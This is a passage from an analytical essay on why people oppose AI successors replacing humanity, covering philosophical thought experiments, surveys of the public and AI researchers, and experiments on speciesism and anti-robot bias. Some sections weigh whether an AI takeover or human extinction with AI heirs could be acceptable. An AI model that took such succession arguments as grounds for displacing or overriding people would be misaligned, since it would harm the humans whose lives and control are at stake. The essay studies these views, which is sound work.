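By a shared outlook he means similar interests and values, and a willingness to build on human knowledge, art and traditions. He thinks this matters more than genes, because people in the infertile world would despair at the absence of strangers not descended from them. But those strangers would have both been human and had a human outlook. The case shows that people want more than children of their own, but it doesn't show whether they want humans in particular.

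Danaher reruns the doomsday case with artificial offspring to show that they would do just as well as human ones. The next generation consists entirely of beings like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who have hopes much like ours, and a meteor or a computer virus will destroy them all thirty days after you die. Danaher expects people to feel about as much despair as before, and concludes that they could be equally invested in artificial successors. But the case shows only that people might care a great deal about artificial heirs when there are no others. A family who had to leave their house for a flat would be distraught if the flat burned down, even if they had always preferred the house. To find out whether people cared equally about both kinds of heir, Danaher would have to offer them a choice between human and artificial heirs with the same values and prospects.

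Danaher says artificial offspring could exist alongside biological ones, so he isn't arguing for replacement. He thinks the artificial ones might be better, partly because they could survive long journeys through space and continue human projects after the Sun destroys the Earth. But Scheffler points out that hardly anyone is disheartened that the universe will end in billions of years. People seem to need humanity to last long after their deaths, but not forever. So the artificial offspring's extra durability adds little to what people depend on in Scheffler's cases, unless humans are likely to die out fairly soon.

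Someone who rejects Danaher's artificial offspring may also simply not believe that they feel anything. Danaher replies that we can only infer from behaviour and by analogy that other people are conscious, so artificial offspring that behaved as if they were conscious should worry us no more than future humans do. This doesn't remove the doubt, because other humans also have brains like ours, and a developer could train an AI to behave as if it had feelings.

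### Human values or human beings

A person who wants humans to inherit the world could be attached to the species or to its values. To find out which, suppose one future belongs to AIs that love music, friendship and jokes, and another belongs to biological humans who care only about arranging gravel. Everyone in both futures is conscious, peaceful and equally happy, and people today have agreed to both. Someone attached to human values should choose the AIs, while someone attached to the species should choose the humans.

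The thought experiment works only if the humans' alien values are harmless. If the humans enjoyed torture, anyone would have an impartial reason to prefer the AIs.

Scheffler sees the same implication. He writes that if people care only about their values, human survival is neither necessary nor sufficient, and "human beings without our values would not help". He thinks human survival and human values both matter, so he would presumably rank humans with human values first and AIs with alien values last. That doesn't settle whether he would rank AIs with human values above humans with alien values, which would show which attachment was stronger.

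We can't clearly predict what a partial person would choose here, because people can be partial to different things. Panickssery cares about an unbroken line of descent, so she might choose the gravel arrangers if they had descended from today's humans. But she also wants each generation to endorse the next, and few people today would endorse a future devoted to gravel. The philosopher Johann Frick imagines successive human generations, each unaware that earlier ones existed. They have human ancestors but no shared culture. Someone who cares as much about their future as about an ordinary human one is attached to biological descent, whereas someone who finds it hardly better than extinction is attached to culture and history.

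In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns uses Frick's case and several others to ask what "humanity" means. In one of hers, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, and with it art, science and complex language. In another, a catastrophe leaves a few survivors who can feed themselves but can never rebuild. In a third, everyone lives a wretched life. She suspects many people would say humanity had ended in all three, even though members of *Homo sapiens* were still alive.

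Finneron-Burns then imagines the reverse case, in which no humans are left but conscious machines carry on everything humans value. Bostrom and Toby Ord define humanity broadly enough to include such machines, but she excludes them because she thinks humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. To explain why bodies matter, she appeals to Williams's point that things can matter to us without mattering to the universe. We feel kinship with our own kind, so it matters to us that humans are the ones doing these things.

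Her first three cases support the view that human bodies are not enough. But her reason for thinking they are necessary is a feeling of kinship, which is the partiality the machine case was meant to test for. People without this feeling would have no reason to accept her definition. They could also accept it and still deny that the end of humanity, in her sense, was bad.

Her conclusion is stronger than most partiality requires. She writes that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. Someone partial to humans could still think a thriving civilisation of machines far better than an empty planet. Scheffler, for example, says that new persons might provide some consolation.

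### Gradual change and uploading

Two routes can lead to the same successors. On the slow route, humans alter themselves a little in each generation until, after many centuries, their descendants are digital minds. On the fast route, a company builds exactly the same minds next year and humans step aside. Someone who accepts the slow route but rejects the fast one must be objecting to how the minds came about, not to the minds themselves.

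Many people seem to find slow change acceptable. Finneron-Burns presumes that most researchers who study existential risk would see nothing particularly bad in *Homo sapiens* evolving into another human species with greater abilities. Danaher goes further and says that sufficiently enhanced biological offspring would be equivalent to artificial ones.

But the slow route also lets people notice mistakes and stop. The effective altruist who preferred aliens to AIs was also happy with slow genetic engineering, because each generation could think carefully about which slightly smarter beings to trust next. He could have this reason without caring about descent. A fairer comparison would make both routes equally safe or equally impossible to stop. Anyone who still preferred the slow one would probably be attached to descent or continuity.

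Uploading transfers a mind from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's workings. If the person survives the transfer, everyone could upload and the human species would disappear without anyone dying. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, calls this a "benign" form of extinction. If the transfer only makes a copy, everyone dies and copies take their place. Two people with the same motives may therefore disagree about uploading because they disagree about whether the person survives. Anyone using this case to study motives first has to ask what people believe about survival.

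In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) describe a version in which the successors need not have anyone's mind. Their example comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to have a robot adopt her sick daughter's mannerisms and live as the girl if she dies. They imagine robots that learn people's voices, knowledge, tastes and affections in this way and gradually replace them, until the last humans have found suitable copies. In a reply to another critic, they explain that this is not uploading, because the robots would have only human-like knowledge and dispositions.

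A visitor might hardly notice the change, so someone who mainly wanted human ways of life to continue might accept it. Someone attached to the people themselves would find it dreadful.

### Heirs for a doomed species

Lavazza and Vilaça propose these robots only as a last resort, in case climate change or a virus makes human extinction unavoidable. The robots would take nothing from humans who would otherwise have lived, so a person who objects only to replacing humans should accept them. Panickssery, who made an exception for nearly inevitable extinction, presumably would. Someone who still refuses probably thinks the robots' existence would be worthless or bad.

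Lavazza and Vilaça think that even robots without consciousness would preserve part of the value of the human world. The robots could behave morally, and they might restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards conscious beings like us. But if they did restart life, most of the value would lie in the conscious beings that evolved later. That would be a reason to build the robots, but it would not show that the robots' own existence was worth anything.

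Erler doubts that existence without consciousness would be worth much. He asks how many people would want to live longer if they had to spend the extra years like a sleepwalker, unaware of what they were doing, even if they became superb pianists or finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He thinks few would. This is a good test of the value of consciousness because the sleepwalker is human. Someone who sees no point in those years has a reason unrelated to species for rejecting unconscious robots.

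Erler also thinks the effort might better go toward preventing extinction, though he accepts that some kind of insurance could be sensible. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, answer that people can do both. They also suggest partly biological successors, with lab-grown human brain tissue connected to digital devices. Such hybrids might reassure people who think consciousness requires biology. But they would also be partly human, so someone who rejected the robots but accepted the hybrids might be motivated by doubt about machine consciousness or by partiality toward humans.

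### A good century or two bad years

One of Barnett's critics had claimed that human extinction is extremely bad according to common-sense morality. Barnett wanted to show that people care less about the human species than they say, so he asked them to imagine two futures.

| | First future | Second future |
|---|---|---|
| Time left for everyone now alive | 100 more years | 2 more years |
| What their lives are like | Utopia | Hellish and brutal |
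| How they die | Peacefully and without pain | Painfully |
| Who comes next | Sentient aliens | A completely distinct set of humans |

He suspected that most people would far prefer the first future, even though humanity goes extinct in it. He inferred that people may have some preference for avoiding extinction, but that it is far from their main concern.

Most people would probably choose the first future, but only the last row of the table is about species. The choice also depends on how long people live, how good their lives are and how they die. With eight billion people, the first future contains 800 billion years of good life before the aliens arrive, and the second contains 16 billion years of misery before the new humans do. People who choose the first don't think having humans rather than aliens afterwards is worth that much loss and suffering, but they might think it is worth a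 smaller sacrifice, such as a year of everyone's life.

The new humans are also strangers. They aren't anyone's descendants, so a person who wants her own family line or culture to continue has no special reason to prefer them to the aliens.

In a better version, everyone lives a good century and dies painlessly in both futures. Equally happy successors then replace them, aliens in one future and unrelated humans in the other. If people had no preference between the two, that would show that species matters little to them for its own sake. If they then preferred their own great-grandchildren to both, the likely reason would be descent or culture.

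Barnett accepted that his choice doesn't apply directly to AI. He is partial too, but to people alive today. He roughly values aligned AIs built tomorrow at 100 per cent, aligned AIs built in a century at 50, unaligned AIs built tomorrow at 15, and unaligned AIs built in a century at 25. He explained that he values the people, relationships and communities that exist now more than humanity as a species, and that many of them will be gone in a hundred years.

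### Making the successors happier

Another way to measure an attachment to humans is to make the successors steadily happier and see when the person gives in. Suppose she gives human welfare k times the weight of AI welfare, and thinks there is a probability p that the successors feel anything at all. If they would be m times as happy as humans when they did, she should accept them once

p × m > k.

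So she changes her mind when m reaches k / p. These invented figures show the difficulty.

| Objector | Weight on humans (k) | Probability that AIs feel anything (p) | Switches when AIs are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial and confident | 1 | 100% | more than equally happy |
| Impartial and doubtful | 1 | 2% | more than 50 times happier |
| Partial and confident | 50 | 100% | more than 50 times happier |
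| Partial and doubtful | 50 | 2% | more than 2,500 times happier |

The impartial doubter and the confident partialist both refuse successors that are ten times happier than humans and accept successors that are a thousand times happier, although only the partialist favours humans. An interviewer could tell them apart by asking how likely they think it is that such AIs would feel anything, even if the AIs in the story do have feelings.

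Someone who refuses the offer however much happiness it promises may have a strict rule against killing or dispossessing people, or may care about values that happiness can't replace. She may also find the offer less believable as it grows. If she thinks it a tenth as likely to be true each time the promised happiness rises tenfold, the expected happiness stays the same and a bigger promise won't persuade her. People react in much the same way to investments that promise enormous returns. A flat refusal is therefore poor evidence of speciesism.

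### Several sufficient reasons

Changing one feature at a time can mislead when a person has more than one sufficient reason to object. Suppose she thinks that lack of consent, lack of consciousness and the loss of human values would each make a succession unacceptable. If an interviewer stipulates only that the successors are conscious, she still objects because the other two problems remain. The same happens if he fixes only consent or only values. He might wrongly conclude that none of the three matters to her and that she is simply prejudiced against machines.

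The remedy is to also start with an ordinary generation of human descendants, whom she accepts, and add one feature of the feared successors at a time. This shows whether a feature is sufficient for her objection, while removing it from the feared case shows whether the objection depends on it. If she objects as soon as the descendants lack consciousness, that lack is sufficient. If she objects when they are made of silicon but are otherwise just like human descendants, then being machines is sufficient, provided she believes that they are the same in every other way.

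Six features give 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, which is too many to ask one person about. The two starting cases, six removals and six additions make only fourteen cases. These are enough to find reasons that are sufficient alone, but they would miss some that matter only in combination. For example, a person might accept successors without human values, and successors that arrived without anyone's consent, but refuse successors with both faults.

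### Answers to a different question

All these tests work only if people answer the question as asked, but someone told that the successors are certainly conscious may still picture a chatbot. Even a philosopher who wrote the story may be unable to set aside his beliefs about the real world, and other people have less practice. Scheffler admits that guesses about how we would react to his cases are of doubtful reliability and impossible to verify.

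People may also distrust the thought experiments themselves. Someone who wanted to build the machines would tell this sort of story, in which everyone agrees to die out and the machines turn out to be delightful. It can be sensible to refuse all such offers without working out what is wrong with each one, but this policy might look like speciesism in every row of the table.

One way to test whether someone objects specifically to machines is to replace the AI successors in the story with happier, unrelated humans. If she refuses them too, her objection is not specific to machines, but she might be attached to existing people and cultures or might distrust the story. Asking her about a perfectly safe drug that would make everyone now alive happier and replace nobody helps distinguish these motives. If she refuses that as well, she probably distrusts stories with such convenient guarantees.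 An experimenter could also give each volunteer only one version, so that nobody could tell which feature had changed and adjust their answers to look consistent.

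## Surveys of the public and of AI researchers

A thought experiment can separate one person's motives, but we need surveys to learn how common each motive is. The surveys below mostly asked about laws, rights and the conduct of AI developers, so they are indirect evidence of people's views on succession. Someone might support a ban on smarter-than-human AI now to give people time to design a better successor, while someone else might oppose a ban because she expects AI to remain a tool.

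### Support for banning advanced AI

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey tracks what American adults think of AI. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report its first three rounds in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. They asked the same questions of 1,232 people in late 2021 and 1,169 different people in April and May 2023. Between May and July 2023, they asked another 1,099 people a partly new set of questions, with more about safety. They matched each sample to the census by age, gender, region, ethnicity, income and education, and the margin of error is about three percentage points. Participants read a short definition of sentience before answering.

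People responded to statements such as "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". They could choose three degrees of agreement, three of disagreement, or "no opinion". The percentages for the third sample exclude people who had no opinion (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). Every proposed ban had majority support in 2023.

| Proposed ban | April–May 2023 | May–July 2023 |
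|---|---|---|
| Robot-human hybrids | 67.8% | 72.3% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 65.8% | 71.1% |
| Sentience in AI | 61.5% | 69.5% |
| Data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | – | 64.4% |
| General AI smarter than humans | – | 62.9% |

In 2021, 57.7 per cent of respondents wanted to ban sentient AI, while forecasters had predicted only about 24 per cent. The 2023 figures date from the months after ChatGPT became famous, and opinion may have changed since.

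Fear alone could explain much of this support, since people who expect smarter machines to kill them can want a ban without having any view on the value of the machines' lives. In the second sample, 75 per cent thought AI might harm future generations and 59 per cent thought it might harm them personally. In the third, 48 per cent agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction.

The first two rows of the table are harder to explain. Enhanced humans would surely be conscious and would be somebody's children, so doubt about machine feelings and loyalty to human descendants give no obvious reason to ban them. Pauketat and colleagues also found general opposition to uploading human minds. They prefaced one of their questions with arguments on both sides, including the worry that uploaded people would no longer be truly human. Some respondents may be attached to humanity roughly as it is now,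 in the way Cohen described. They may also distrust the companies that would sell the enhancements, or dislike unfamiliar technology in general.

Pauketat and colleagues came closest to asking about succession with a question taken from a tweet. It asked which universe was better and offered "one without humans" as an answer. The question didn't mention AI, so someone who chose that answer might have been picturing a world of plants and other animals. None of the questions in the third round asked people to explain their answers.

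### Wanting a ban and wanting protection

In the spring 2023 sample, 61.5 per cent wanted to ban sentient AI and 37.7 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AIs. The two figures add up to slightly less than 100 per cent, so it is possible that nobody agreed with both statements.

Torture provides a better test. About 76 per cent of the same sample agreed that torturing sentient AIs is wrong. If a share A of people accept one statement and a share B accept another, the share who accept both is at least A + B − 100 per cent. Here that is

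61.5 + 76.4 − 100 = 37.9 per cent.

So roughly three in five supporters of the ban, at the very least, also thought it wrong to torture the machines they wanted to ban. (The figure is approximate because people could answer "no opinion".)

Someone who disregarded machines would have no reason to condemn torturing them. A person can consistently support a ban on creating AIs and condemn torturing them, just as one can want breeders to stop producing dogs that struggle to breathe and still be kind to the dogs already born. Some people may want the ban for the AIs' sake, since 56 per cent supported a global ban on applications that put AI welfare at risk.

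This evidence counts against the view that people disregard sentient AI entirely, but not against milder ways of favouring humans. Someone who thought a machine's pain mattered a tenth as much as a human's would still condemn torturing a machine. Respondents were also much less concerned about control than about cruelty. Only 45 per cent agreed that it is wrong to reprogram a sentient AI without its consent, though hardly anyone would accept doing the same to a human adult.

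Supporters of bans also tended to care less about how AIs are treated. Pauketat and colleagues found that people who were more cautious about AI development were less concerned about the treatment of AIs and less supportive of a bill of rights for sentient ones. This lack of concern may explain part of the support for bans, though the correlation could also arise because fear makes it harder to sympathise. Whether people agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans had no clear relation to their caution or their moral concern. This suggests that a wish to keep humans above AIs is not the main reason people want bans, though one statement is a crude measure of that wish.

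The main AIMS rounds included two questions about substratism, the idea that AIs fundamentally count for less than humans and other biological minds. Anthis and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can check more directly whether people who hold this idea are more likely to support banning sentient AI.

### Whether the word "sentient" changes the answers

If people cared only about species, a machine's ability to feel should not matter to them. Anthis and colleagues asked about all AIs in one 2023 sample and about sentient AIs in the other.

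| Statement | Agree, all AIs | Agree, sentient AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Torturing them is wrong | 60.7% | 76.4% |
| Physically damaging them without their consent is wrong | 46.2% | 65.1% |
| Reprogramming them without their consent is wrong | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| They should have legal rights | 26.8% | 37.7% |
| I would consider joining a demonstration against their mistreatment | 29.3% | 35.6% |

The word "sentient" seems to affect people's answers, but the two samples also answered at different times, and one was asked more questions about danger. Support for banning sentient AI differed by eight points between the samples even though the question was the same, so the smallest difference in the table could have nothing to do with sentience. The differences for torture, damage and reprogramming are about twice as large as the eight-point gap, so sentience probably explains at least part of them.

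### What people would grant an AI that has experiences

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that put the same questions to 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey defined "subjective experience" as the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view. The paper gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI systems with such experience exist.

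| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The two groups disagreed more about which tasks an AI could do without subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list that most researchers thought required it. When asked about very capable AI successors, many members of the public might therefore picture beings that feel, while researchers might picture beings that may not.

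Dreksler and colleagues also asked which rights and duties an AI should have if the respondent were confident that it had experiences. Because the question assumes this confidence, doubt about consciousness shouldn't explain the answers. Strong majorities in both groups wanted such AIs to be accountable for their actions, and more people agreed than disagreed that the law should protect them. Support was lowest for autonomy, for political rights such as voting, and for claims on energy and maintenance. People who would deny a conscious AI a vote would presumably not want it to run the world. They might oppose AI voting out of partiality toward humans, or because software could copy itself and outvote everyone else.

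Both groups were much less willing to protect the welfare of AIs with experiences than to protect animals or the environment. Their support for protecting these AIs was closer to their support for protecting businesses. This fits poorly with Kagan's suggestion that most people are personists, since an AI that could reason and feel would be closer to being a person than a hen is. But Dreksler and colleagues asked about AIs with experiences, not about AIs that were persons, and some respondents may have imagined simple systems.

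Respondents also said how confident they would have to be that an AI had experiences before giving it any moral consideration. The median was 67 per cent for the public and 65 per cent for researchers. Someone who weighted interests by their probability would give an AI some consideration at much lower levels of confidence. These high thresholds might reflect a bias against machines, or a fear of wasting concern on things that feel nothing. Asking the same question about crabs or insects would help distinguish the two explanations.

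### A ban that most people did not support

Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for a ban than the AIMS researchers had. In their 2024 survey, 31 per cent of the public agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, 41 per cent disagreed, and 28 per cent were neutral or didn't know. AIMS had offered no neutral answer, which accounts for some of the gap. Excluding the 28 per cent raises support in the 2024 survey to 31 / 72, or 43 per cent, still well below the AIMS figures. The remaining gap may exist because "sentience", the term AIMS used, sounds more alarming than "subjective experience", or because opinion shifted in a year.

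The form of a question can change the result even within one sample. When Anthis and colleagues asked people in spring 2023 how many years it would take for AI to become sentient, 10 per cent said it would never happen. When they asked the same people whether AI could ever be sentient, 24 per cent said no.

Among the public, 41 per cent agreed that developers should never choose to build AIs with experiences, and 31 per cent disagreed. The figures for a government ban were reversed, with 31 per cent in favour and 41 per cent opposed. Some people apparently think that building such an AI is wrong but that the state shouldn't forbid it. AI researchers were more permissive on both questions. Only 17 per cent thought developers should never build such AIs, and 66 per cent opposed a government ban.

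Some 59 per cent of the public and 46 per cent of researchers thought that AIs with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than AIs without them. Learning that a successor was conscious might give these people a reason to fear it more, whereas a utilitarian would usually find it reassuring.

The public was more cautious than researchers about creating such AIs. But once the AIs existed, 49 per cent of the public would give them rights to things like energy and maintenance, compared with 35 per cent of researchers.

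### How many AI developers accept human extinction

The best-known figures for the other side come from conversations that Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has had with hundreds of colleagues in the field. Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, wrote that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He wrote that many had told him humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive.

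According to AI Frontiers, he has also estimated that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5 per cent because they think it will be fitter to survive. If the two groups don't overlap, the total is 15 per cent, above the top of his 2024 range. But they may overlap, he may have changed his mind, or "professionals" may cover more people than "developers".

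These are one person's estimates. Critch did not draw a random sample or report asking everyone a standard question. He has worried about AI since 2010 and now runs a healthcare company partly to keep the economy serving humans, so colleagues may be especially likely to raise the subject with him. A remark that humanity should die out is also easier to remember than a conversation about something else. But an ordinary poll could undercount people who hold this view, because some may have learned to keep quiet about it. After posting successionist views, Michael Druggan announced that he no longer worked at xAI and gave the posts as the reason.

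A writer's off-the-record interviews with researchers at leading AI companies suggest the same thing, but don't give a number. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes a smaller group in her introduction to a podcast about the interviews. This group has "successionist-lite" views, meaning they are indifferent to AIs running things instead of humans, or would even prefer it. These views are about control, so people who hold them could still want humans to survive.

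Critch thinks people accept succession for many reasons, though he gives no percentages for them. He says some are angry at what humans have done to other species, some care more about their own or their group's goals than about humanity, and others regard AIs as children or have fallen in love with one. Several of these attitudes are as partial as anything in Panickssery's writing. Whether someone accepts or rejects AI successors is therefore not enough to show whether they are impartial or speciesist.

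### Questions that could reveal a motive

If a survey asked only whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, the answers would depend on what respondents imagined. *Unpicking Extinction*, an essay on how people disagree about the end of the species, argues that it matters whether humanity leaves a successor, when the end comes, and how the last generations live and die. One reader replied that he could hardly think of his own murderer as a worthy successor, but saw nothing bad in humanity gradually turning into something else, so he could honestly answer the survey question either way.

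A better survey question would specify, as a thought experiment does, whether humans consented, whether anyone died early and how happy the successors were. Respondents would then say whether this future was better than, worse than, or about as good as one in which humanity continued.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 85 per cent of people reject replacement in the plain version and 60 per cent in the detailed one. About a quarter of people would then have an objection that depended on harm, consent or consciousness. The 60 per cent who still objected would not all be partial to humans. Some would care about art or curiosity, which the question didn't guarantee, and some wouldn't believe the question's description of the AIs.

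To tell these people apart, the pollster would have to ask for their reasons, preferably in their own words before showing them a list that might suggest some. The answers would also show who had rejected the premise, for example by saying that machines can't feel.

Consciousness, consent and early death can each be present or absent, which makes eight versions of the question. If 1,100 respondents each answered one version, each version would get about 137 responses, and the margin of error would grow from three points to about eight. The pollster could combine versions to measure the effect of consent alone, but she would need a much larger sample to find out whether consent matters only when the successors are conscious.

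## Experiments on bias toward humans and judgments of extinction

Controlled experiments can test motives that pollsters have to guess at, but nobody seems to have run one on AI successors. The closest experiments examine whether people would save a human or an equally intelligent alien, how they feel about robots that pass for human, and how much worse they think it would be for everyone to die than for most people to die.

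### A scale for speciesism

Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, developed the Speciesism Scale, a questionnaire that measures speciesism in the descriptive sense. In five studies of online volunteers and students, they found that scores vary widely between people but stay stable over four weeks. People who score high also tend to score high on racism, sexism and homophobia, and on social dominance orientation, the belief that stronger groups should dominate weaker ones. According to Caviola's *The Psychology of Speciesism*, they also tend to be less empathetic and less open-minded in their thinking. Men score higher than women, but age and education make no difference.

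The scores also predict behaviour. When people could give money to help either dogs or pigs, high scorers were more likely to choose dogs. They were also more willing to spend time helping homeless people than campaigning for the basic rights of chimpanzees.

Beliefs about intelligence and suffering explained only a small part of how people treated different species. People were much more willing to help a severely mentally disabled human than a chimpanzee, even when they believed the chimpanzee was more intelligent and could suffer more. This is some evidence that species matters to people apart from mental capacity. But the disabled human still belongs to a species whose members can usually reason, and some philosophers think this membership gives her a higher moral status.

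The correlation with racism gives little support to Page's charge against Musk, because it holds across many people and any one person can favour humans without being racist. The scale also concerns animals, and it isn't designed to separate strict speciesism from partiality like Panickssery's.

### Mental capacities or being human

Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, tried to separate these explanations in six experiments with 2,217 Americans recruited online. In the first two, a human and a chimpanzee had a fatal disease and there was only enough medicine for one. The researchers specified how mentally advanced each patient was and in some cases made the chimpanzee cleverer than the human. A third experiment replaced the chimpanzee with a monkey or a member of an invented alien species.

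| Patients | Save the human | Either, or toss a coin | Save the other | Average preference for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and equally advanced chimpanzee | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% | 1.07 |
| Human and more advanced chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% | 0.42 |
| Human and alien from a species as clever as humans | 55.1% | 36.4% | 8.6% | 0.65 |
| Human and monkey | 85.3% | 8.4% | 6.3% | 1.51 |

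The last column shows how far the average answer was from neutral, in standard deviations. As a rule of thumb, psychologists call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Each of the last two rows averages four dilemmas, including some where the human was the cleverer patient and some where the human was the less clever one.

Most people favoured the human even when the chimpanzee was just as advanced, so differences in mental ability can't fully explain the preference. Mental ability still mattered, since the preference shrank by more than half when the chimpanzee was cleverer. When people compared a mentally advanced alien from the cleverer species with a human who had only basic capacities, their average answer was almost exactly neutral.

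People also treated aliens better than monkeys with the same capacities. Caviola and colleagues tentatively suggest that people may be biased against animals in particular. If so, experiments with animals exaggerate how strongly people would favour humans over other beings, perhaps including AIs.

These experiments separate the effect of species from that of mental capacity better than any others here, but they depend on participants accepting the descriptions they read. In the first experiment, the researchers asked participants to rate each patient's mind and excluded 41 people who still rated the chimpanzee lower. The pattern of results was the same when they were included. The alien experiment had no such check on individual patients, so some participants may have pictured a less intelligent alien than the one described.

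### Who is doing the rescuing

Caviola and colleagues varied the species of the rescuer to distinguish strict speciesism from partiality, which would let every species favour its own. They asked 214 people what a rescuer who could help only one of two victims ought to do. The rescuer was either a human or an alien called an Atlan. Some of the victims belonged to a second alien species, the Bredlans, and all three species were equally intelligent.

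| Rescuer | Victims | Save the human | Toss a coin | Save the alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human and Bredlan | 48.1% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| Atlan | Human and Bredlan | 18.2% | 71.8% | 10.0% |
| Human | Human and Atlan | 55.8% | 43.2% | 1.0% |
| Atlan | Human and Atlan | 13.6% | 46.3% | 40.1% |

The first two rows have the same victims but different rescuers, and the Atlan has no tie to either victim. Support for saving the human falls by 30 points when the Atlan is the rescuer, so about three fifths of it seems to depend on the rescuer being human too, which is partiality. The 18 per cent who still wanted the Atlan to save the human look more like strict speciesists, but 10 per cent chose the Bredlan, so some of these answers may be close to random.

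In the last row, only 13.6 per cent thought that an Atlan should save a human over another Atlan. But people were less willing to let the Atlan favour its own kind (40.1 per cent) than to let the human do so (55.8 per cent). Some seem to allow humans a loyalty that they would not allow aliens. Only about a hundred people answered for each rescuer, so each percentage could be off by almost ten points. Even so, the most common answer in three of the four rows was to toss a coin, which favours neither side.

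An earlier version with chimpanzees, which had 394 participants, gave similar results. Of those who read about a human rescuer, 79 per cent said he should feed trapped humans rather than equally clever chimpanzees. When the rescuer was a chimpanzee, 60 per cent said it should feed the chimpanzees.

### Helping humans and harming others

People's answers reflected McMahan's distinction between helping and harming. In another experiment in *Humans first*, with 249 people, 63 per cent said they would help a human before an equally capable alien, but only 35 per cent said they would harm the alien to help the human. With monkeys instead of aliens, the figures were 82 and 57 per cent. The two questions are not perfectly matched, because people could choose to do nothing in the harming question, whereas both options in the helping question required them to act.

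Part of the resistance to an AI takeover could come from a refusal to trade lives at all. In a study reported in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola 2022), 84 per cent of participants said that it could never be right to kill ten humans to save pigs, however many pigs it saved. This resembles the refusal to let 10²³ happy successors outweigh the people an AI takeover would kill. But 47 per cent said that it could never be right to kill ten humans to save other humans, so more than half of the refusal remains when everyone is human. The rest could come from the difference in species or from beliefs about pigs' minds, which the study did not try to equalise.

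Kahane and Caviola also describe an experiment in which 603 participants rated sacrificing ten things to save a hundred of the same kind, from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). The average rating was 3.3 for sacrificing humans, 4.7 for animals, and 5.8 for objects such as paintings and chairs. Since people hesitated slightly even over objects, someone's reluctance to destroy an AI would not prove that they thought it could feel.

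### Children favour humans less

Panickssery thinks that her preference for her own kind is biologically hardwired. If it is, one might expect young children to share it. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 622 people, adults and children aged five to nine, whether they would save humans or varying numbers of dogs or pigs. Almost every adult would save one human over 100 dogs or pigs. The children often chose to save several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's. They valued pigs less, but most would still save ten pigs over one human.

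*Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* (2025) reports that researchers in Poland have replicated this finding and that British children aged nine to eleven score lower than adults on a measure of speciesism. Kahane and Caviola conclude that the full adult preference for humans probably emerges only in early adulthood.

These results don't show whether people favor humans for their species or for their minds. A child and an adult could apply the same principle and still judge differently, if the child thinks dogs have thoughts and feelings much like her own and the adult doesn't. The preference's late appearance also doesn't show that people learn it from others, since biologically hardwired traits such as beards can appear late too. The results do count against the idea that people are born ranking one human above a hundred of anything else.

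### Robots that pass for human

The experiments in *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) come closer to AI successors. In one, 301 people imagined shopping at a pharmacy. One group saw a photograph of a woman who worked there. Another saw the same photograph but read that she was an advanced robot, and a third saw a real robot called Erica. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how comfortable they would be. The average rating was 9.1 for the woman, 5.4 for the supposed robot with her face, and 3.9 for Erica. The first two groups saw the same photograph, so looks can't explain the gap of 1.5 standard deviations between their ratings.

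De Freitas and colleagues attribute the gap to speciesism. Participants rated the humanlike robot 1.7 out of 10 for having consciousness and a soul, and the woman 8.6. The researchers argue that people deny robots these qualities because robots are not biological.

But the study's participants were not told that the robot was conscious. In a similar experiment, 201 people read that the robots were "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way", but the details that followed were about looks, movement, conversation and work. Someone can believe all of that and still doubt that the robot feels anything, as biological naturalists do. After the researchers adjusted for beliefs about whether the worker was alive and had an inner life, ratings of the robot's shop were about as high as ratings of the human's. Doubt about machine minds explains these results at least as well as loyalty to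 one's species does.

Another experiment supports this reading. Two hundred people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Those told that robots could have conscious minds were more comfortable with a shop staffed by robots (5.1 out of 10, compared with 3.9) and more interested in having one as a companion (3.5, compared with 1.9). They also felt more strongly that robots blurred the line between humans and machines, which should have made robots less appealing to anyone who mainly wanted to protect that line. The experiment had no human worker for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the original gap would have remained.

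The researchers also adapted the Speciesism Scale to robots and gave it to 610 people. The 65 per cent with the highest scores rated the shop 1.3 points lower when its worker was a humanlike robot, while the rest rated it about the same either way. But one statement on the scale was "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". People might agree with this because they think robots will never feel anything, so a high score may partly measure the same doubt.

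The best evidence of bias comes from an experiment with 519 people. Some read that humanlike robots would be sent to work in radioactive mines, where they would die early. These participants rated the robots' ability to understand harm at 40 out of 100, compared with 47 among people who read nothing about the robots dying. They also showed less moral concern for the robots (35 versus 51, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations). People who read that the robots would wear out with age gave nearly the same ratings as those who read nothing about the robots dying. People may have played down the robots' minds to feel better about using them, much as Jaquet thinks they do with animals they eat.

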